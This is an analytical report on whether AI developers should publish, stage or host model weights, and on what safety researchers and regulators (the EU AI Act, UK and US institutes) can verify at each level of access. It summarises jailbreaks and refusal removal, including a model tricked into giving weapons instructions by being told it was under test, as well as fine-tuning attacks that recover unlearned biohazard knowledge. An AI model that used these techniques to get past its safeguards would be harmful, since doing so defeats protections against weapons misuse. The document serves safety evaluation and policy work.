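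The stronger part of the argument for keeping weights with the developer is that a model's uses are hard to predict. OpenAI wrote that laboratory tests cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a model. A developer that hosts its model can learn from real use and correct its mistakes. It therefore has a reason to keep the weights even if it doesn't know that the model is dangerous, as long as it thinks it might later learn something that would change its mind.

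### What a host can catch

In its comment, OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to support their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

More recently, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When a host catches someone misusing a model, it can make the model safer against later users.

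The companies themselves reported both examples, and neither shows how much misuse went unnoticed. A banned user can also switch to a public model, so a ban limits what they can do only to the extent that the hosted model is more capable than the best public one.

Published models offer no comparable record. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. Toh and Jain note that a developer evaluates one model before release, but other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and upload the results. The original evaluation does not show whether these new versions are safe, and the developer cannot test them all.

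Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, to produce instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons by persuading it that it was running in a test environment. Jailbreaks like this, which use only text, also work on hosted models, but a host can block one for every user as soon as it learns of it. Mindgard reported the problem to Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and had received no reply. Even if Moonshot had fixed it quickly, the fix would not have reached copies that people were running themselves.

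### How much hosted fine-tuning can replace

Hosting a model is an adequate substitute for sharing its weights only if people can adapt a model they do not possess. In 2022 Shevlane expected hosted fine-tuning and tools for inspecting a model's workings to provide some of the advantages of open source. If Thinking Machines is right that such access now provides most of them, there is little case for giving weights to product developers, whether in stages or all at once.

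In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found hosted methods more restrictive, more expensive and limited to what the developer had chosen to implement. Services have since become more flexible, but some limits come with hosting itself. Customers have to send their data to the host, the host can retire the model, and customers cannot shrink the model to fit a small device or run it offline.

Nobody has measured what share of the benefit this leaves out, and "most" could mean different things. Hosted fine-tuning may well satisfy most customers, but not those such as the hospital, the bank and the security team investigating a break-in.

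### Amodei's reply to the letter

Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign the July letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that this left the company alone in defending a business model on which Google and OpenAI still depend. Critics accused Anthropic of trying to get open models banned to protect that business. On 27 July, the company published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

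Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model.

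He disagreed with the letter that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects wide access to help attackers more in biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long defence takes.

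This is a reason to doubt the letter's general claim, but it doesn't show that any existing open model poses such a threat. Amodei says so too, and wants tests to settle the question. He proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be required to pass through testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with weaker models exempt. He accepts that the rule would need to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective.

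Amodei does not say what a developer should do with an open model that fails the tests. The developer could keep the weights, or share them with a few groups while looking for a remedy, so his position is compatible with staging. It is less compatible with American policy. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. The exemption covers models made by American companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

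### Staging as a slower leak

The objection to staging from this side starts with Shevlane's observation that people who have information can easily pass it on. Every laboratory, agency or company that receives the weights is another place from which someone could steal or share them. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's attempt to restrict who could obtain its first LLaMA model in 2023 as an example of how hard such limits are to enforce. On this view, staged disclosure leads to public release anyway, but at a time the developer did not choose. Criminals might get the weights while honest users outside the chosen groups are still waiting.

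Hosting may also only delay the spread of advanced capabilities. OpenAI told NTIA that today's most advanced capabilities will "eventually proliferate widely" as methods spread and computing power becomes easier to obtain. It recommended using the time to prepare, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models. This is very close to the argument for staging, and the remaining disagreement is whether those operators need the weights or can prepare just as well with hosted access.

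### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much power a few companies should have over a widely used technology, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever fully resolve that part. The rest depends on questions that evidence could answer. For each question, the table gives the answer that would most help each view.

| Question | Would favour public release | Would favour keeping the weights | Would favour staged disclosure |
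| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much harm does publication add to what hosted and existing public models make possible? | Little | A great deal, for as long as anyone can foresee | A great deal at first, much less once defenders have prepared |
| Does wide access help attackers or defenders more? | Defenders, even if everyone starts on the same day | Attackers, even if defenders start early | Defenders, but only if they start early |
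| How much of the benefit requires holding the weights? | Most of it, for users nobody could list in advance | Very little | A good deal, for groups small enough to vet |
| Do unselected outsiders find dangers that chosen experts miss? | Often | Rarely, and hosted research access is enough to find the rest | Rarely, provided the experts have the weights |
| How long do restricted copies stay restricted? | Not long, so the restriction mainly delays honest users | Not long, so each recipient adds to the danger | At least until the stage ends |

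The strength of each case may differ by field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer, so a three-month head start could be ample for fixing software but almost useless for developing a vaccine. But a general-purpose model's abilities are all stored in the same weights, so a developer cannot publish the part that helps programmers and withhold the part that helps someone make a virus. Unless the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge before release, the decision for the whole model depends on the field where defence is weakest.

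## What safety researchers can do only with the weights

There is fairly strong evidence that researchers who can only send questions to a model and read its answers miss problems that others find by examining its internal workings or retraining it. However, a developer can give outsiders this deeper access on the developer's own machines without handing over the weights, so the evidence supports deep access more directly than it supports sharing weights. Researchers need their own copy for work that remote access doesn't allow. At present that includes a great deal, because outsiders rarely get deep access to closed models.

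### What each kind of access reveals

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, picks one and repeats the process. The calculation passes through many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The weights determine how each layer turns one list into the next.

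| What the researcher can use | What it is | A research task that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | The text the model produces | Count how often the model helps with harmful requests |
| Output probabilities | The chance the model gives to each possible next token | Measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear |
| Gradients | Numbers showing how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail |
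| Activations | The intermediate numbers inside the model | Check whether the model registers something it does not mention |
| Edited or retrained weights | A version of the model with some of its numbers changed | Find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed |

Even simple measurements take far fewer runs when researchers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token. Suppose a safety update is meant to make a model ten times less likely to answer a certain prompt with a particular dangerous sentence, from once in 1,000 replies to once in 10,000. A researcher who sees only outputs would have to collect tens of thousands of replies to confirm this. With the probabilities, the researcher can calculate how likely the sentence is from a single run, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

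*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) groups these kinds of access into levels. Black-box access covers only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or certain activations. White-box access is unrestricted access to everything in the table. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets a researcher run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights.

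In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, de facto white-box access allows every method of attacking, interpreting and fine-tuning a model that full white-box access allows, but doesn't let researchers copy the weights. In principle, a good enough remote service could support all of this research. Nobody has yet built one for the leading closed models, and Casper and colleagues call the design of a comprehensive, flexible and secure service an open area of research.

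An auditor checking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might test whether the model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can compare replies to liberal and conservative users, but finding no difference in a thousand conversations does not rule one out in the next. With access to activations, the numbers the model computes internally, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program does no better than chance, the model is probably not registering the user's politics and so cannot adjust to them. If the program succeeds, the auditor still does not know whether the model adjusts its answers, since a model can register a fact without acting on it.

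### What questions and answers miss

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to explain why the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, since some untried prompt may bring out something worse.

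Casper and colleagues describe other weaknesses of black-box audits. An outsider cannot test a hosted model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its decision helps little, because the explanation often does not match the process that produced the decision.

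In 2022, Meta's AI researchers compared their own language model with OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could use only through an API. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that Meta's model was much better at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.76 against 0.35 in one version of the test. They suspected that the API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, but they could not check this without the weights, which would have let them run GPT-3 on its own. They also failed to reproduce GPT-3's published results on a reading test.

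Gradients help researchers search for inputs that cause failures and that human testers would be unlikely to think of, including strings of apparent gibberish that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows how useful gradients are, but it also weakens the case for sharing the weights of each new model, since researchers can learn something about a closed model by working on a public one.

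*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats this as the minimum an auditor needs, and notes that the method works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters a lot for a hosted model, because the public will use it with its filters on. It disappears if the developer is considering publishing the weights, because users could then remove the filters and retrain the model, and a test of the hosted version would not show how those modified versions behave.

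### Tests that alter the model

Che and colleagues tested how much an evaluator gains from being able to change a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight methods of "unlearning", or training meant to make a model forget, to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

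They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. They measured success with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Guessing gets about 25% right. The table gives the results for the original model and the best version from three of the eight methods.

| Model | Score before any attack | Score after the best prompt attack | Score after the best tampering attack |
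| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting best removed the knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have seen a score of 28%, barely better than guessing, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering brought the score back to 66%. Only Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering well, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently. For every method that left the model useful, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points. That is very little training, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

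Anyone deciding whether to publish weights needs this result, because the public could do the same. Che and colleagues argue that it matters for hosted models too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate, erring on the high side, what a prompt that nobody has invented yet might achieve.

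The exceptions show that the estimate is not a guaranteed maximum. Tampering also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. All 65 models were versions of one small Llama model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. They found a similar pattern when they tried to break the refusals of nine other versions of the same model, but nine were too few to establish how well one kind of attack predicts the other.

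### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI ran a much more expensive test of this kind on gpt-oss before it published the weights. Its researchers retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

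The retrained model almost never refused a harmful request, and it kept its general abilities. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it declined to answer, so its score didn't measure what the model knew. The retrained version beat experts, who scored about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

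Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, largely because of general failings such as poor management of time and tools.

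OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those could do and overstated the difference gpt-oss would make. But they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, with training methods that outsiders do not have.

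Staged disclosure could let someone else make that judgement before publication. But the recipients would need money and expertise as well as the weights. Few university laboratories have a million dollars for one experiment, or experts who can write new biology tests.

### Sending the experiment to the weights

The simplest way to let outsiders retrain a model without giving it to them is a fine-tuning API such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, where researchers can write the formula that scores the model's errors. In August 2026 the company offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to each successful applicant for safety research on open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests studying whether a safeguard can survive later fine-tuning, whether training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones, and how quickly safeguards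 weaken as an attacker uses more time and data to remove them. These topics suit a fine-tuning API well.

Each of these projects involves retraining a model many times and comparing the results, which a fine-tuning API allows. However, $50,000 is at most a twentieth of the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker, so a grant would pay for small studies of worst-case risk but not a repeat of OpenAI's study. The credits also tie the research to one company's service and rules.

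Those rules matter most for adversarial fine-tuning. A host that blocks customers from training a model to help with weapons will also block researchers who want to learn what an attacker could achieve, unless it makes an exception for them. Some researchers have managed without an exception. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to overcome GPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's API. But researchers who depend on gaps in the host's controls can no longer run their experiments once the host closes those gaps.

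A fine-tuning API also may not show researchers the model's activations, and Thinking Machines does not list them among the things Tinker's users control. Studying them remotely takes a different kind of service, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which researchers at Northeastern University built with US National Science Foundation funding. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with NNsight, a free programming library. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to a server that already has the model in memory. The server runs the model, carries out the operations at the chosen points, and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

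In one demonstration, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three of the numbers inside one of its layers to a high value. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can use experiments like this to find which parts of a model affect whether it tells the truth, but they can't run them through an ordinary API.

Researchers can also use NDIF to calculate gradients, test changes to the weights and run short training procedures. They work on a copy of the weights that stays on the server, so one person's changes do not affect anyone else's experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the service saved researchers time on models with 3 billion weights or more, because they did not have to load the models themselves.

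NDIF spares researchers the expense of hardware for studying models whose weights they can already obtain, but it does not give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to run the same system on their own servers, saying this could be done without revealing the weights. Anthropic has had an internal tool called Garçon since at least 2021, which lets its own researchers inspect and alter large models remotely. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, so several users cannot safely work on the same copy of a model. Opening a tool like that to outsiders would require tighter limits on what the code can do.

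Casper and colleagues warn that a researcher could reconstruct the weights from some internal values, such as the products of weights and activations. A developer therefore has to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over which ones. They also describe a proposal to give auditors a complete mock model, on which auditors can develop tests before submitting them to run on the real one. This would work for a planned audit but less well for exploratory research, where an unexpected result on the real model would often call for a new experiment.

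Even with an excellent remote service, outside researchers have to stop their studies when the developer retires the model. The developer can also see which weaknesses they are looking for, and may change the model before they have finished.

Researchers who work on public models can also publish their altered versions. Che and colleagues released 64 of theirs so that others could test new attacks and defences on them. A laboratory given secret weights under contract could not do this, because every altered version would contain most of the original. Even the researchers included in staged disclosure would therefore lose some of the scientific benefit of public release.

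### Computing power and missing information

A laboratory gains little from weights it cannot run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internal workings of language models and found that most researchers had studied models far weaker than the best available ones. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, although much better models were free to download. These 2024 figures suggest that a lack of hardware and engineering was holding this research back at least as much as secrecy was.

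Models have since become larger. One with 700 billion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and holding it in memory would take eighteen H100 processors, which cost roughly $450,000. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 700 gigabytes and would need nine processors, at roughly $225,000. Retraining all of it would take about 5.6 terabytes at the rate that Solaiman and colleagues calculated for Llama 3.1 405B, or around 70 processors costing $1.75 million. Many studies would cost far less, because researchers can rent the machines and use lighter methods of fine-tuning that change only a small share of the weights. They would still have to split the model across several machines, which takes engineering skill that many research groups lack.

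A developer could give the weights of a restricted model to a single shared research service. NDIF already admits users to a model only if the model's provider has authorised them, so it could in principle hold weights that the public does not have. Dozens of laboratories could then examine and alter the model, while the developer would have to trust only one outside organisation to guard the weights. The laboratories would depend on the service instead of the developer. Nobody appears to have tried this with a leading closed model.

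Researchers also need information that the weights do not contain. Casper and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a large model well depends on code and settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months working out. An outsider without these may fine-tune the model badly and underestimate how dangerous it could become.

Research on leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data shows how much such details can matter. In a 2026 paper, Casper and other co-authors report that some teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss seems to have had little effect. The company used about half as much of certain biology data as it had for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two models scored about the same on biology tests.

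Outsiders cannot easily tell why the results differ, because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed. Only OpenAI could make the comparison with o4-mini, because it involved retraining a closed model. Having the weights of gpt-oss would not let outsiders do either.

### OPT-175B, weights on request

In May 2022, Meta released language models with up to 66 billion weights to everyone, but shared the largest, OPT-175B, only with researchers who requested it and qualified. OPT-175B was about as capable as GPT-3. Meta also published the code and a logbook of problems from training, so that recipients would have some of the information that the weights don't contain.

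Zhang and colleagues argued that a few wealthy laboratories should not be the only ones able to study how large language models work, or to define what counts as harm, bias or toxicity. In their own tests, OPT-175B showed a stronger preference for stereotypes than GPT-3 in most categories. Researchers who received the weights could look inside OPT-175B for the causes, which they could not do with GPT-3.

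The release of OPT-175B was staged disclosure in the strict sense. It is a useful precedent for the procedure but weak evidence about safety, because the model was far less capable than the ones that now worry people. At 16 bits per weight, it fitted on five of the large processors of its day. The paper announcing the arrangement could not show how well it would work.

### Who counts as a researcher

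Meta offered OPT-175B to people affiliated with universities, government, civil society or industrial research laboratories. Affiliation is easy to check, but requiring it excludes independent researchers, and it does not show whether an applicant is competent or trustworthy. The tampering study's team included people from universities, a government institute, a start-up and a training programme for new safety researchers. A developer that accepted only established institutions might have turned some of them away.

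Defining "researcher" narrowly also affects what researchers find, because recipients who share a background tend to look for the same problems. The evidence for deep access comes partly from such a group, since Stephen Casper of MIT helped write the 2024 paper on audits, the tampering study and the 2026 review of open-weight safety. The results may still be right, but this overlap is a reason for other teams to repeat them.

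Kembery and colleagues warn against being too careful about whom to admit. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones will not be, now is the best time to study how models fail, and a long vetting process would waste some of that time. How much research this would delay is hard to estimate. Che and colleagues have measured part of the benefit of deep access for tests of dangerous knowledge, but no comparable experiment shows how much faster other safety research would go with the weights.

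### Publication and dependence on the developer

Safety research sometimes produces findings that would help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the retrained weights private. Outsiders who received weights under contract would also have to decide what to release, but the developer might have a say in those decisions.

The developer's interests would not always match the public's. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of letting outsiders examine its model closely. A company could reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before researchers announce it. If it could forbid publication altogether, the public would hear mainly about tests that went well.

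Researchers with their own copy also depend less on the developer. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators, including government ones, often get only black-box access and have days instead of weeks to work. They recommend continued access to the same version of a model, so that others can repeat a test and the developer cannot report only its best results. A copy of the weights provides this, at least until the contract ends, but researchers who criticise the current model could still lose access to the next one.

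### Misuse by a recipient

A researcher who can retrain a model or use a version without refusals could use it to do harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to plan a cyberattack. Others could misuse what an honest evaluator learns, such as how to get past the model's filters. Evaluators who work for several AI companies might also accidentally carry technical secrets from one to another.

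Most of these risks also exist with remote access, but the developer can then watch for them and end the access. Handing over the weights adds the risk that they will leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Casper and colleagues argue that contracts, training and professional rules could reduce the danger from auditors to roughly that posed by the developer's own staff, who may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor because rival companies try to recruit them. The comparison is fair for one or two auditors, but a developer that shares weights with fifty laboratories also depends on the security of fifty computer systems.

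Casper and colleagues suggest bringing researchers to the model instead. Researchers could have full white-box access in a secure room at the developer's offices, but could not take the weights with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in a similar way, sending more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. This would suit an audit lasting a few weeks, but it would be much harder to use for a doctoral student who needs the same model for three years or a laboratory on another continent.

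## What supervisory authorities need and what they can demand

Supervisory authorities want much of the same access as safety researchers, but use it to check a developer's claims. A developer may report that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and that the version it tested is the version it will release. An authority that only reads the report has to trust the developer on both points. How much an authority can check by testing depends on where the model runs during the test and who controls the machine.

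In 2026 the European Commission gained an explicit power to request access to weights. The UK and the US rely mainly on cooperation from developers, and there is no public record of either country's testing institute receiving the weights of a closed model.

### Where the testing happens

An authority can receive the weights and run them on its own computers, or send staff to work on them at the developer's site. It can also test the model over a network while the developer hosts it with the safeguards switched off. These tests often use a "helpful-only" version, which follows harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

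| Arrangement | What the authority can verify | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority receives the weights | What this exact file can do, including after fine-tuning, and whether the developer later publishes the same file | That the developer supplied the right file and the methods that get the most out of it |
| Staff work at the developer's site | The same, if they can run their own code; also the filters, servers and records, if they can inspect them | That the developer's machines are running what they appear to run, and that nobody is recording the tests |
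| The developer hosts the model with safeguards off | That the model can do any harmful task it completes in the test | That no filter is still on, that this is the most capable version and the one due for release, and that nobody is recording the tests |

When an authority tests a model hosted by its developer, it most needs to trust the developer if the test finds nothing. A model that fails to break into a practice network may lack the ability, or the developer may have left a filter on. A successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, whatever else the developer might be hiding.

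Switching off the safeguards still makes hosted tests much more informative. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who test only the commercial version can mistake the effect of its safeguards for a lack of ability, and that request limits may leave them with too few results for statistical conclusions. Seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, helps them tell a refusal from a real failure.

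An authority has the strongest reason to ask for the weights when the developer plans to publish them, since the public will then be able to retrain the model. A leak from the authority would also do less damage in this case, because it would only bring publication forward by a few weeks, unless the developer had cancelled the release because of the tests. If the model will stay on the developer's servers, a leak would release something the developer never meant to publish, and the authority could learn nothing from its copy about the filters that users encounter.

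### Checking a published file with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.

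An authority that tests a model before the developer publishes the weights can later check whether the public file is the one it tested. It records the file's hash during testing and compares it with the hash of the public file after release. If the hashes match, the files are the same. If the authority publishes its hash, anyone who downloads the model can make the same check.

To cheat, a developer would need two different files with the same hash, one to show the authority and one to publish. Even if it varied both files to find a match, it would need about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would take roughly ten trillion years.

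A mismatch is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what changed. Storing the same model at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 changes the hash, and so does further training that makes the model dangerous. The authority can record a hash for each version the developer plans to publish, or repeat the conversion and compare the results. It also needs the hashes of the settings files that come with the weights, because those files affect how the model processes its input.

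The authority itself has to calculate the hash from the file that the test machine loads, because a developer that hosts the test could send a correct hash of one file and run another.

### Checking a hosted model

People who use a hosted model never receive the weights file, so they can't check it against the authority's hash. The developer could run a different model on its servers or change the model after the test, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in 2025 for ordinary commercial reasons. A model with the same weights can also behave differently if the developer changes its standing instructions, filters or tools, which the hash doesn't cover.

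The chips in the developer's servers could help an authority check which model is running. Some processors can hash the software they have loaded and sign the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An authority that trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which program is running. If that program hashes the weights before loading them, the signed result can cover the model too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, commits its signatories to using such hardware, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights. Using it to prove to an authority which model is running would be a further step.

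The authority would also need to know that customers' requests reach the servers it has checked. It could send requests from accounts the developer does not recognise and compare the replies with those of the tested model. If the developer sent a random 1% of requests to another model, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test requests reached it, since the chance that none did is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The authority would still have to notice the difference, which is easier if the service reports the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in each reply.

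Charnock and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing its data. They think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably at scale. For now, an authority can check a published model by downloading it and running a free program, but has to combine several imperfect methods to check a hosted one.

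### What EU law reaches

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the Commission demand information and test models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. Article 91 does not mention weights, but the Commission could plausibly use it to demand the hash of every version a company has deployed.

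*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Article 92 doesn't mention weights either, but the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a provider that refuses.

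The European Commission removed most of the doubt in July 2026, when it adopted detailed rules for these evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may ask to access, including model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it is in use. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The regulation took effect on 10 August.

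EU law now covers access to model weights, but access does not necessarily mean receiving a copy. Each request must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could ask a company to deliver the file or to let officials work on it at the company's site. A company unwilling to deliver it could argue that on-site work would serve just as well. The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) would support that argument because it allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary.

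Article 78 also requires authorities to protect what they receive and to delete it once they no longer need it. After deleting the weights, the Commission would have to ask for them again to repeat a test. If it had kept the hash, it could confirm that the company had sent the same file.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The power is much more useful before publication than after. However, Article 92 lets the Commission investigate, and developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. There is no public record of the Commission obtaining a model's weights.

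### What the Code of Practice gives evaluators

The Code of Practice mainly concerns independent evaluators. Developers that sign it must appoint them for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search.

Under the Code, evaluators receive "adequate access", which can include activations, gradients, raw output scores, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes an evaluation period of at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Its list of what evaluators should receive does not include weights, and a developer could provide everything on the list through remote white-box access.

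The Code grants this access only "as appropriate", and its definition of that term covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels of access:

- Black-box access with minimal information counts as best practice, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- Grey-box access with substantial information counts as the state of the art, and might suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
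- White-box access with comprehensive information counts as more innovative, and might suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

The Commission may not share their interpretation. If it is right, a developer could in some cases comply with the Code without letting evaluators see any of the model's internal values. An evaluator judging whether to publish weights could reasonably ask for the third level, because the decision depends on the results and is irreversible.

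### The British and American institutes

The UK has no equivalent of Article 92. The AI Security Institute tests closed models when their developers agree. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies that the British government published in 2024, include external evaluation but do not give the institute a legal right to any model.

Evaluators have sometimes had very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, at most a quarter of the 20 business days in the Code. There is no public record of a developer giving the institute the weights of a closed model.

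Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. There is no public record of a developer giving CAISI the weights of a closed model either. Both institutes can download public models, so they need a developer's cooperation only for closed models and unreleased open ones.

Little research has examined the details of these arrangements. Kembery and colleagues observed in 2024 that most work on model access dealt with public access and neglected access for governments and safety institutes. They recommended that institutes run the same dangerous-capability tests with different kinds of access, which would show how much a government loses by accepting a hosted model instead of the weights.

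### The American review of up to 30 days

President Trump created another route to early access on 2 June 2026 by signing the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers to share the most capable models with the government. Under the scheme, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select.

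The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones qualify. The order involves the Commerce Department through the head of NIST but does not name CAISI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and left Commerce out of the consultation. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

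Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, so the full period would roughly match the one in the Code of Practice. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

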